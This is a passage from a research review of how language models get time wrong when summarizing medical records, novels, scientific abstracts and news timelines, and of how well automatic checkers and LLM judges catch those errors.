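In 175 more serious errors, the model gave a date to something that the source left undated. Of these, 151 concerned drugs that patients were already taking when they arrived, and 24 concerned personal details. The model typically tied a long-standing fact to the admission, much as in GPT-4o's timeline collapse. A drug that someone has taken for years then appears to have started on the day they entered the hospital. If the patient had a rash the week before, a reader would wrongly rule out the drug as its cause.

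The opposite mistake, dating a new problem to before admission, can also do harm. One patient in the study had been paralyzed for about 30 years and became depressed during a three-week hospital stay, after their breathing got worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the model had tagged the depression PRE ADM, the timeline would not show that it began in the hospital.

The tags are badly suited to finding continuity errors. PRE ADM covers both things that ended before the stay and things that were still going on, while the THYME scheme separates these into "before" and "before and overlapping". A drug listed without a date therefore gets the same tag whether the patient stopped it years ago or still takes it. A continuity error could be counted only indirectly, for example as a wrong date range.

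#### What the LLM judge missed

The researchers also had a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, look for the same errors. It reported 602 errors about time, almost the same total as the human reviewers, but only about two-thirds of these were in statements the reviewers had also marked.

The judge missed 169 of the 175 invented dates, accepting them as correct rather than giving them a different code. The paper's figures imply that it missed roughly a tenth of the other 433 errors. It also reported 200 errors that the humans had not. Of these, 136 concerned wrong date ranges or dates that were too coarse, where the rules leave some room for disagreement.

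This weakness affects the choice of model as well as the error count, because the researchers had used the judge to choose Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11 candidates. On a scale from 1 to 5 for tag accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.83 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.81. A judge that accepts nearly all invented dates can't determine which of two models with such close scores invents fewer. Larger differences are more believable, such as the gap between these two models and Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 3.44.

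### From a corrected timeline to prose

The 608 errors were in a list of tagged statements, which few doctors would read. To produce readable summaries, Zhang and colleagues corrected the list and then had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn it into prose about a third shorter than the original document. Any wrong date in these summaries should therefore be a mistake the model made while writing.

The judge flagged 262 errors in the 52 summaries, and human reviewers upheld only 39. One summary had 100 of the flags, and the reviewers upheld five of them. Even without that summary, they upheld only 34 of the other 162 flags, or 21%. The 39 upheld errors were spread over 13 summaries. At least 34 of them must concern time, because the judge flagged only five errors of any other kind.

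The count of 39 leaves out any errors that the judge failed to flag. Some of the 39 may also be harmless. For example, the model broke the rules if it put an exact date and an approximate one under the same heading phrase, even if both referred to the same day.

The rules could also produce misleading sentences. If the source didn't show on which day of the stay something happened, the model was supposed to tag it with the whole stay, and the writing prompt then required "Approximately from" followed by both dates. If a patient received one dose of a sedative on an unknown day, the summary would read, "Approximately from 2010-01-06 to 2010-01-10, the patient received a sedative." Most readers would think the sedation lasted five days. "Once between January 6 and 10" would be correct. Reviewers following their rules wouldn't mark the sentence as an error, because they compare the dates in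 the summary with the dates in the timeline, and those match.

### Records that cover more time

*Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of the earlier preprint on long clinical texts. "Longitudinal" here means hospital stays of more than three days. The models that wrote discharge summaries received only the last 24 or 48 hours of data from each stay, an average of about 500 or 1,940 tokens (words or pieces of words), respectively. In another task, models wrote the doctor's assessment and plan for each day. In one version of this task, they received all the earlier daily notes, and the input reached nearly 10,000 tokens by the fourth day.

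The five models were open, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers scored the summaries mainly by how closely their words and meaning matched what doctors had written. These scores don't measure how often the summaries get time wrong, and they may be barely affected by such errors. Discharge summaries scored slightly higher when the researchers shuffled the tables of measurements. They suggest that the order of the measurements carries little information because patients are usually stable just before discharge.

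One emergency physician read ten pairs of summaries by Qwen2.5 and noticed that the model often kept diagnoses that were outdated or that doctors had ruled out. For example, if a doctor suspects pneumonia on Monday and rules it out on Tuesday, a summary on Friday shouldn't list it as a current illness. The review was meant to collect impressions and did not measure how often time errors occurred.

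Kruse and colleagues also gave models their own earlier notes instead of the doctors' notes, and scores generally fell. They think errors may build up from one day to the next. The same could happen over years if each new summary of a patient's history started from the previous one, but their test covered only days.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) used records that cover at least two years. To protect patients' privacy, seven British family doctors invented 70 patients and wrote ten consultation notes for each. GPT-4 summarized every record in about 100 words, and so did a doctor who hadn't written it. Three other doctors then rated each summary without knowing its author.

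The raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's 70 summaries and 12 in the doctors' 70. The study doesn't report how many concerned time, but at least one partly did. GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. The doctor had actually increased it because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. Nobody could have known at the time whether the disease was worse, because the patient hadn't yet had the repeat blood test.

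These results are encouraging, but a record of ten short notes is easy to summarize. A real file may contain hundreds of notes, many of them partly copied from older ones. A 100-word summary also has little room for dates, which limits how many date errors it can contain.

A brief search found no audits of real charts covering many years, or of how summaries handle interrupted treatment, though a longer search might find some. Filchenko, Zub and colleagues observe in *Bern sleep–wake Registry* that little is known about how well models capture repeated instances of a diagnosis, even when they only have to extract them from a record. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) proposes testing summaries on patients with discontinued drugs, old diagnoses and several admissions. Continuity errors seem most likely in these cases, but the test is only a proposal.

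### Why the rates can't be compared

| Study | Period the source covers | Model | Who checked | Time errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* | Latest hospital stay | GPT-4o | 21 physicians, one per case | Not counted (99 summaries) |
| Wrenn and colleagues | One phone call | GPT-4o | Two residents per summary | 2 of 31 summaries with a wrong order, 7 of 31 with unstated times |
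| Zhang and colleagues, timelines | One hospital stay, plus the history in its discharge summary | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Annotators and clinicians, every statement | 608 in 15,891 statements |
| Zhang and colleagues, summaries | The same, after corrections | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human reviewers, judge's flags only | 34 to 39 in 52 summaries |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Patients' entries between appointments | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | The app's makers, after an LLM judge | Not counted separately (23 of 103 summaries checked) |
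| Kruse and colleagues | Last 24 or 48 hours of a stay | Qwen2.5 | One physician | Not counted (10 pairs of summaries) |
| Shemtob and colleagues | At least two years, invented | GPT-4 | Three doctors per summary | Not counted separately (11 inaccuracies in 70 summaries) |

The 6.5% from the phone calls can't be compared directly with the 3.8% from the hospital timelines, because the first is a share of summaries and the second is a share of statements. Zhang and colleagues found 608 time errors in their 52 hospital timelines, and 50 of the timelines (96%) had at least one.

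The gap between the two figures grows with the length of the text. If each statement independently has a probability *p* of containing an error, a text with *n* statements has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of containing at least one. With *p* at 3.8%, the chance is 18% for 5 statements and 54% for 20. With 306 statements, an error is practically certain. The formula is only a rough guide because real errors probably cluster, since one misread date can spoil several statements. But it shows that a model could seem to get worse just because it wrote longer summaries.

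Order errors involve pairs of events, so their rate should be calculated per pair. If each phone call summary mentioned ten events, the 31 summaries would contain 1,395 pairs. Two reversed pairs would then be about one in 700, which looks much lower than 6.5% of summaries. Wrenn and colleagues don't report how many events the summaries mentioned, so readers can't calculate the actual rate per pair.

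The studies' error rates wouldn't be comparable even with the same denominator, because the studies also differed in what they looked for and how carefully they looked. Zhang and colleagues had people check every date and counted a missing day of the month as an error. The residents who listened to the phone calls wrote down whatever they happened to notice. Checking the same phone call summaries by the stricter method would probably produce a higher error rate.

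Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems. In the study of family doctors, GPT-4 and the doctors summarized the same 70 records at about the same length, and the same group of people rated both sets of summaries. The counts of 11 and 12 inaccuracies are therefore fairly comparable, though neither is limited to errors about time.

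## Errors found in summaries of books, news and research papers

The audits of medical summaries mostly covered a single hospital stay. Researchers have also checked model summaries of novels and long-running news stories, which cover far more time. Most of these studies measured accuracy in general, so only some of their results separate errors about time from other errors.

### Novels

For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues hired 14 people to check language models' summaries of books they had already read for pleasure, since few people will read a whole novel just to check a summary. The 26 books, all but one of them fiction, averaged about 121,000 tokens. Most came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned from other people's summaries of them.

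The check had four steps:

1. Five models summarized each book in about 600 tokens.
2. GPT-4 split each summary into short claims, 3,158 in all.
3. Someone who had read the book judged whether each claim was faithful.
4. The same reader commented on the list of claims as a whole, including any problems with chronology.

| Model | Tokens read at a time | Claims rated faithful | Summaries faulted for chronology |
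|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 61.5% |

Altogether, readers faulted the chronology of about 58 of the 128 summaries, or 45%. Claude 3 Opus declined to finish two more. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are not estimates for current models.

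Readers judged 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful but still faulted the chronology in a third of its summaries. Checking claims one at a time doesn't show whether they are in the right order. One reader complained that a summary of a romance put a proposal, a run through the city and the opening of a pop-up in the wrong order, though each claim could be faithful on its own.

The 45% is only a rough rate of order errors. Readers saw GPT-4's list of claims instead of the summary itself. The prompt told GPT-4 to keep timing information where possible, but GPT-4 may have dropped an "earlier" or a "meanwhile" that made the order clear. Some departures from a book's order are also harmless. One novel jumps back and forth between three stories, and GPT-4 Turbo's summary told them one after another, each in the right order. A reader noted this and called the summary good.

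Splitting books into small pieces may have made chronology errors more common. The model summarized an average book in about 60 pieces of 2,048 tokens, then merged neighboring summaries in pairs until one was left. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, but readers faulted the chronology less often for GPT-4 Turbo, which processed far more text at once. That difference is only about three summaries, so it could easily be chance.

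Span errors are harder to find in these results because Kim and colleagues sorted unfaithful claims by whether they concerned events, states, causes and so on, and had no category for time. For example, one summary says royal fairies' magic appears after 25 years. According to the reader, they are born with magic, which reaches full strength at 25. The summary is wrong about when a state began, but the researchers filed the claim under "state", along with mistakes about characters' personalities and relationships.

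Kim and colleagues also tried to replace the readers with models. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time. Its F1 for identifying unfaithful claims was only 0.58, and because it checked each claim separately, it could not have detected when a summary listed claims in the wrong order.

### Research findings that lose their past tense

Medical researchers often report results in the past tense, writing for example that a treatment "was safe" for the patients they studied. "The treatment is safe" is a broader claim, because it extends the result to the present and to other patients. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models make this change from past to present tense.

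Researchers compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, all from leading journals. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: changing the past tense to the present, dropping words that limit a claim to certain people or numbers, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT's summary changed this to "does not significantly increase".

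For four older models, the researchers counted changes of tense separately. These are the results for 200 abstracts when the prompt simply requested a summary:

| Model | Past changed to present | Present changed to past |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 43 (21.5%) | 17 (8.5%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41 (20.5%) | 8 (4%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 (11.5%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Claude 2 | 10 (5%) | 13 (6.5%) |

The percentages in the middle column understate the tendency because 108 of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, leaving 92 that a model could broaden. GPT-4 Turbo changed the tense in 41 of those 92 (45%), and Claude 2 in 10 (11%). Claude 2 was about as likely to make the opposite change, so its errors look more like random changes of tense than a bias toward the present.

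For newer models, Peters and Chin-Yee report only how many summaries broadened a conclusion in any of the three ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 14 of 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o for 48 and LLaMA 3.3 70B for 71. Most of these cases probably include a change of tense, because in the older models' results the total always equals the number of tense changes. This is presumably because sweeping statements and recommendations are normally in the present tense.

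Asking for accuracy made most models do worse. When the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of past findings it put in the present tense rose from 41 to 47. GPT-3.5 Turbo's count rose from 23 to 33, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest instructing models to report results in the past tense. This seems more promising because it addresses the specific mistake, but they didn't test it.

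Human experts were better than models at avoiding broad conclusions. In summaries of 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for specialists writing for a medical digest. This comparison combines all three kinds of broadening, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from tense.

These results show models removing time limits that the source contained, much as the models in Panthi and colleagues' study turned "am working" into "works". Sometimes the limit was an explicit period. One abstract reported that a diabetes drug beat a placebo "through 26 weeks", and LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" without mentioning the weeks. The results don't measure continuity errors, though. A drug that worked in a trial in 2020 probably still works, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions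 were justified.

### Timelines of news stories

In timeline summarization, a system receives a large set of news articles about one topic, with their publication dates, and must produce a short list of dated entries. An entry might read "1999-01-07: The Senate opens the impeachment trial of President Bill Clinton." Researchers compare the list with a reference timeline, usually written by journalists or other experts.

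Anchoring errors are easy to see in timeline summaries. *Follow the Timeline! Generating Abstractive and Extractive Timeline Summary in Chronological Order* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example from before chatbots were common. In the source, Michael Jackson's first solo album came out in 1971 and his sixth, "Thriller", in 1982. A faulty summary merged the two and listed "Thriller" as his first album, released in 1971.

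#### How researchers score a timeline

Date F1, one of the two standard measures, is the F1 score for the dates alone. A date counts as correct if it also appears in the reference.

The other measure compares wording. It pairs each entry with a reference entry that is close to it in both text and date, then counts the words or pairs of neighboring words they share, giving less credit the further apart the dates are. *DTELS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that checks whether the entries report the same facts, so a paraphrase doesn't lose points. If the dates are *d* days apart, the entry keeps 1/(*d*² + 1) of its credit.

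Suppose the reference has three entries about Clinton: the House impeaches him on December 19, 1998, the trial opens on January 7, 1999, and the Senate acquits him on February 12. A system gets everything right except the date of the acquittal, which it gives as February 13.

- **Date F1:** Two of the system's three dates are in the reference, and it found two of the reference's three. Precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, or 0.67.
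- **The DTELS score:** Two entries keep full credit. The third is one day off, so it keeps 1/(1² + 1), or half. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83.

Date F1 would also be 0.67 if the system had put the acquittal in 2009, because it counts only exact matches. The DTELS formula takes the size of an error into account, but only over a few days. An entry keeps 20% of its credit if it is two days off, 2% if it is a week off and about 0.1% if it is a month off, so an error of a month and an error of several years score almost the same.

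That scoring may suit breaking news, but not a life history. The invented patient's record gives only months. If the reference stored "March 2009" as March 1 and a system wrote March 15, the entry would lose 99.5% of its credit even though both dates fit the record.

Date F1 can also reward a false entry. *NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a system wrote that the Senate had voted to convict Clinton on February 12, 1999. The Senate acquitted him that day, but date F1 gives the entry full credit because the date is correct. A measure of word overlap would also give it some credit, since descriptions of an acquittal and a conviction on the same charges share many words.

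Neither of the standard measures recognizes a continuity error. A full timeline of the patient's treatment has six entries, one for each start and stop. Here are two incomplete ones:

- Started the drug in March 2009, stopped in June 2019
- Started the drug in March 2009, stopped in August 2009

Both summaries contain two of the six dates and no wrong ones, so each has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and a date F1 of 0.5. But the first suggests that treatment lasted ten years, while the second correctly describes one course of treatment and leaves out the others.

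#### Where the errors enter

A system that builds a timeline with a language model usually works in two stages. The model first summarizes each article in a dated sentence, then merges the sentences about each event into one entry. Lyu and colleagues sampled the output of both stages and had volunteers mark the errors.

| Stage | Summaries checked | Error counted | Share with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
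| Summarizing one article | 1,500 | Content that the article contradicts or doesn't contain | 28.6% |
| Merging summaries of one event | 300 | Missing important information | 23.7% |

Neither figure separates errors about time from other errors. Most wrong dates probably enter at the first stage, because that is where the model decides when each event happened. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends heavily on this decision. For each event, it uses the date that appears most often among the article summaries, so a single wrong date does no harm if most of the others are right. This doesn't help if most summaries share a mistake, such as giving the publication date instead of the date of the event.

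The system tries to prevent errors by asking the model five questions about each article before it writes the summary, including one about the date of the event. Removing that question lowered date F1 slightly on all three benchmarks, from 0.541 to 0.526, from 0.305 to 0.275 and from 0.230 to 0.213. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might gain less.

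Date F1 measures whether a system agrees with the reference about which events matter as well as whether it dates them correctly, and the published scores don't separate the two. The system has to choose a few dates out of the hundreds that the articles mention, and it loses points whenever it chooses a real event that the reference omits. A date F1 of 0.230 therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the dates were wrong.

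Lyu and colleagues also had people compare 217 of their system's entries with those of an earlier system. The judges preferred the new entries for faithfulness 68% of the time. But the researchers compared only entries that had the same date in both timelines and in the reference, so the judges could not catch events placed on the wrong date.

#### Shorter timelines

*DTELS* tests whether systems can adjust a timeline's level of detail, since someone following a local disaster may want every development and someone catching up on a long war may want only five entries. It covers 543 Chinese news topics, with 55,432 articles. Each topic has a full reference timeline of 9 to 200 entries, plus one of ten entries and one of five.

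In the table, "match" is the average score per entry from the formula above, as a percentage. "Supported" is the share of facts confirmed by the articles nearest in date. GPT-4o graded coherence, which includes whether the entries are in chronological order.

| Model and input | Match, full timeline | Match, ten entries | Match, five entries | Supported, five entries | Coherence, five entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
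| Qwen1.5-110B, articles summarized by date, then merged | 28.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 81.1 | 86.7 |
| Yi-medium, all articles at once | 9.9 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 51.3 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o, all articles at once | 6.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, name of the topic only | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 39.0 | 97.5 |

In the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo had no articles, so it had to make up a timeline from the name of the topic. Its timelines had the highest coherence scores of all, although the articles supported only 39% of their facts. It is easy to write an orderly list of dates that doesn't have to match real events.

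The very low scores for short timelines are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's five-entry timelines almost never matched the reference, yet the articles supported 88% of their content. GPT-4o may have chosen real events that the reference left out, but this can't fully explain the low scores, because supplying the correct dates barely helped on short timelines. It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 0.8 to 1.2 on ten-entry timelines, compared with 24.2 to 36.8 on full timelines.

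Shortening a history with gaps can mislead readers in a way these scores don't measure. A system that cuts the patient's six starts and stops to two may well keep the first and last, since those look the most important. *DTELS* measures how many events a timeline skips between neighboring entries, but not whether the remaining entries will lead a reader to a false conclusion.

### Chatbots' answers about the news

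Press reports have also claimed that chatbots get the order of news events wrong. One, titled *AI struggles to distinguish opinion from reality*, lists chronology among models' weaknesses. The claim is consistent with a large study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, though the article may rest on other research.

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. They rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

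The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact, but not chronology separately, so neither number is a rate of errors about time. The closest thing to a measurement of these errors is a comparison between two questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 46% of the answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU suggests the Yemen story's "intricate timelines" are part of the reason. They may be, but the two questions differ in many other ways.

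The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, defines chronology errors as including putting events in the wrong order, treating past events as future ones or future events as past, and confusing separate occurrences of a recurring event, such as the British elections of 2017 and 2019. In one example, Copilot wrote in June 2025 that two astronauts were expected back on Earth in February, when they had already returned.

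Outdated answers are a separate category, which includes some that are faithful to their sources and some that are not. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited reported his death and his successor. Copilot said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden, which was faithful to its source, a 2023 article, but out of date.

### Which errors the researchers counted

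| Study | Continuity errors | Order errors | Span errors | Anchoring errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Not counted | Summaries with a complaint about chronology | Mixed with other unfaithful claims | Mixed with other unfaithful claims |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Not counted; changes of tense are related | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Lyu and colleagues | Not counted | Not counted | Mixed with other unfaithful content | Mixed with other unfaithful content; partly reflected in date F1 |
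| *DTELS* | Not counted | Part of the coherence score | Not counted | Partly reflected in the penalty for wrong dates |
| EBU | Not counted | Mixed with other problems of accuracy | Mixed with other problems of accuracy | Mixed with other problems of accuracy |

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* contains a real example of a continuity error, though nobody counted how often such errors occurred. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Perplexity how long Vladimir Putin had been president of Russia, and Perplexity answered 25 years. LRT's journalist pointed out that Putin spent four of those years as prime minister. Perplexity had given the whole period from the start of his first presidency to 2025, instead of the roughly 21 years he had held the office.

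The journalist also suggested how the error happened. One of Perplexity's sources reported that Putin had ruled the country for 25 years, which is fair because many people think he remained in charge while prime minister. Changing "ruled" to "been president" turned this accurate statement into a continuity error, because he was not president during those years. The same thing could happen to the invented patient if a summary changed "under our care from 2009 to 2019" in a note to "in treatment from 2009 to 2019".

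The toolkit lists the Putin answer under mistakes about "entities and relations", next to one that confuses the Persian Gulf with the Gulf of Mexico. Someone who counted only the chronology category would have missed the Putin answer.

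## Whether automatic checkers notice errors about time

Checking summaries by hand is slow. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients, which took 1,618 hours. Most researchers therefore score summaries with programs. If those programs overlook errors about time, a model could get excellent scores and still mislead readers about when things happened.

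### How the checkers work

The oldest programs count shared words. ROUGE measures how many words, or runs of words, a summary shares with a reference summary. Suppose the reference for the invented patient reads "The job loss came before the divorce" and a model writes "The divorce came before the job loss." Both sentences contain the same seven words, so the version of ROUGE that counts single words gives the false sentence a perfect score. The version that counts pairs of neighboring words still matches five of the six pairs.

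BERTScore compares the meanings of words but has a similar weakness. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) altered facts in reference summaries and scored the summaries again. ROUGE fell from 100 to 82 and BERTScore from 100 to 92, while the paper's own checker fell from 95 to 41. The test altered facts in general, so these figures don't show how each checker handles time.

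Newer checkers compare the summary with the source. Entailment checkers use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. SummaC applies such a model to pairs of one source sentence and one summary sentence, then combines the results. AlignScore uses a model trained on several related tasks. MiniCheck labels each summary sentence as supported by the source or not, and *PrefixNLI* (2025) scores a summary by the share of its sentences labeled as supported.

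Question-answering checkers generate questions from a summary and check whether the source gives the same answers. For the summary "The patient took the drug from 2009 to 2019", the questions might be when the patient first and last took the drug. The source gives 2009 and 2019, so both answers match. A question about whether the patient stopped in between would expose the error, but nothing in the summary would prompt it.

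LLM judges are more flexible because they can read the source and summary together and follow written instructions. They can also explain their verdicts, so researchers can see whether a judge found the actual error or rejected the summary for another reason.

### How a continuity error can pass

Many checkers can't take in a long source all at once, so they search it for relevant passages first. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a common method:

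1. For each summary sentence, find the source sentences that are most similar to it.
2. Add a few neighboring sentences to each, to make short passages.
3. Score the summary sentence against each passage separately, and keep only the highest score.
4. Average these scores over the whole summary.

The third step is a problem for histories with gaps. Here is how it might work on "The patient took the drug from 2009 to 2019", with made-up passages and scores:

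| Passage in the patient's file | Score |
|---|---|
| June 2019: "Stopped the drug today. First took it in 2009." | 0.8 |
| January 2014: "Restarted the drug." | 0.2 |
| August 2009: "Stopped the drug." | 0.1 |

The sentence gets 0.8 because a passage that counts against it can't lower the score. The 2009 and 2014 passages together show a gap of more than four years, but the checker never evaluates them together. Based on the 2009 note alone, the patient could have restarted a week later.

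The correct sentence, "The patient took the drug in three courses between 2009 and 2019, for 18 months in all", could easily score lower than the incorrect one, because probably no single passage mentions three courses or gives the total number of months.

The search in the first step can make this worse because it looks for text that resembles the summary sentence, which here means text about the drug. Notes from 2011 might show that the patient was taking no medication, but if they never mention the drug, the search is unlikely to find them.

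Adding more neighboring sentences wouldn't help much if the relevant notes are hundreds of pages apart, and some checkers barely use the extra text. When Mujahid and colleagues added two sentences on each side of every source sentence, AlignScore's average for summaries of court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64, but the averages for the two versions of SummaC rose by only 0.01 and 0.03. They had no human ratings, so they couldn't tell whether the higher scores were more accurate.

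They also looked at general statements that resemble many parts of the source. For stories and court judgments, checkers tended to score these lower than specific statements, probably because the evidence for them is scattered. For sets of research papers, many checkers scored them higher, perhaps because several papers made the same claim. Repetition could also raise scores in a medical file, where each copy of an old medication list would seem to support the claim that the patient was still taking a listed drug. Chung and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their checker, which treats everything in a patient's record as true, including outdated pasted text.

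Some checkers first split sentences into smaller claims, which can remove an error about time before the check begins. If a patient lost a job before getting divorced, the false sentence "The patient lost a job after getting divorced" might become "The patient lost a job" and "The patient got divorced", which are both true. Kim and colleagues' claims about novels had the same weakness. Existing methods for checking facts about time mostly work on single claims or structured evidence, according to *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026), which is about news articles that arrange true events in a misleading order.

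### Planting errors in summaries of novels

The most direct way to test a checker is to change one thing in a correct summary and see whether the checker flags the error. Researchers then know exactly what is wrong, and they can plant enough errors of each kind to compare them. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025), for example, uses a separate prompt for each type of error, including errors of circumstance and errors in how events are linked, and trains checkers on the altered summaries.

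A planted error may be more obvious than the ones models make on their own, and swapping two events creates no error if the summary never implied an order. A drop in a checker's score also doesn't prove that the checker found the error. When Mujahid and colleagues rewrote summaries without changing their meaning, the scores of all six checkers they tested still shifted somewhat.

*LongNovel* (2026) is the largest test of this kind that separately counts errors in the order of events. It uses passages of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens from Chinese novels and chapters of English ones. The test set has 600 summaries, half of them faulty. Models inserted errors into 156 of the faulty summaries, and most of the others contain mistakes that models made while summarizing.

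The researchers sort errors into eight types: wrong entities, wrong numbers, wrong relationships, wrong events, wrong order, wrong causes, statements turned into their opposites, and invented events. A model creates an ordering error by swapping two consecutive events in a correct summary.

GPT-5.2 found 36% of the errors in the order of events, compared with 83% of the errors in numbers. The exact percentages, 36.25 and 82.81, match 29 out of 80 and 53 out of 64. If those are the counts, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. MiniCheck found none of the errors in order. The researchers conclude that errors in order and causes were generally the hardest for all the models they tested to detect.

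GPT-5.2's instructions listed misordered events as a type of error to look for, but it got credit only if its explanation identified the particular error. A faulty summary could contain several errors, so GPT-5.2 may have rejected some summaries for another reason and missed the swapped events. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

Errors in the order of events were also slightly harder for people to agree on. Two researchers checked 204 of the summaries, and their agreement on the 34 ordering errors was high (kappa = 0.82) but the lowest of the eight error types. Their task was easier than the models' because they compared each faulty summary side by side with a correct one. Their agreement shows that most of the planted errors were real, but it isn't a fair benchmark for GPT-5.2's 36%.

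#### Longer texts

The results by length combine all eight types of error. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries that the checker rejects and the share of correct summaries that it accepts, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
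| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on this task | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |

The researchers report that scores fall as texts get longer. Most of the checkers in the table follow this trend, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better on the longest texts than on the shortest. GPT-5.2's decline could be chance, because there are only 100 summaries at the longest length and the 95% interval for its score there runs from 0.65 to 0.82. It is also unclear whether errors in order become harder to find in longer texts, because there are no separate figures for each error type at each length.

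MiniCheck's results give reason to be cautious about small entailment checkers. At 16,000 tokens, it rejected only 2% of the faulty summaries. Text length can't fully explain this, because Mujahid and colleagues report that the model can read 32,000 tokens at once.

Training made Qwen3-32B much better at noticing errors about time, but the training set included errors planted with the same prompts as the errors in the test. The model may partly have learned to recognize the style of the altered sentences, which wouldn't help with errors that a summarizer makes on its own.

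#### What the test leaves out

*LongNovel* includes no continuity errors, which turn two episodes into one long period, among its planted errors. The closest is a prompt that plants a wrong event by merging two events from different times and places into one event. Another prompt makes something that happened once happen again later in the summary, which is almost the opposite of a continuity error.

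Wrong dates and durations don't have their own category either. The judges' instructions group errors about time with wrong quantities, ages and sums of money. GPT-5.2's 83% may therefore include some span and anchoring errors, but the figure can't be broken down by type of error. A wrong number is probably easier to find than a wrong order, since a checker can often compare a number with a single sentence of the source.

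A checker can miss even a wrong number if the number appears in the source but belongs to something else. In one of the novels, an emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellion, while another 70,000 have left for a different war. In the summary, 70,000 soldiers put down the rebellion. DeepSeek-V4 gave the summary full marks and found no errors. An anchoring error similarly uses a real date that belongs to something else, so a judge that only checks whether the date appears somewhere in the file could miss it too.

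### Content that conflicts with the source

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tests a program that marks the faulty words in a model's output. The program found 76% to 83% of content that had no basis in the source, but only 16% to 18% of content that conflicted with the source. These figures cover errors of every kind, but a real event in the wrong year would normally count as a conflict. Baseless content was nearly five times as common as conflicting content in the test data, and if the training data had a similar mixture, the program had fewer conflicts to learn from.

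Chung and colleagues built a checker for summaries of hospital stays and tested whether the order of the evidence affected its verdicts. The checker splits a summary into statements, retrieves up to 50 relevant facts for each from the patient's record, and uses Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether those facts support the statement. For summaries written by a model, its verdicts on whole sentences matched the clinicians' consensus in up to 92.7% of cases, while individual clinicians agreed with one another in 84.7%.

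The researchers tried listing the facts by date and by relevance, and neither was clearly better. They suggest that the judge was insensitive to the order of the facts and to signs of when things happened. Another possibility is that few of the statements depended on time. For example, the order of the facts makes no difference when checking a statement that a patient has lung disease. Separating the two explanations would require running the same comparison on statements about order, dates and durations.

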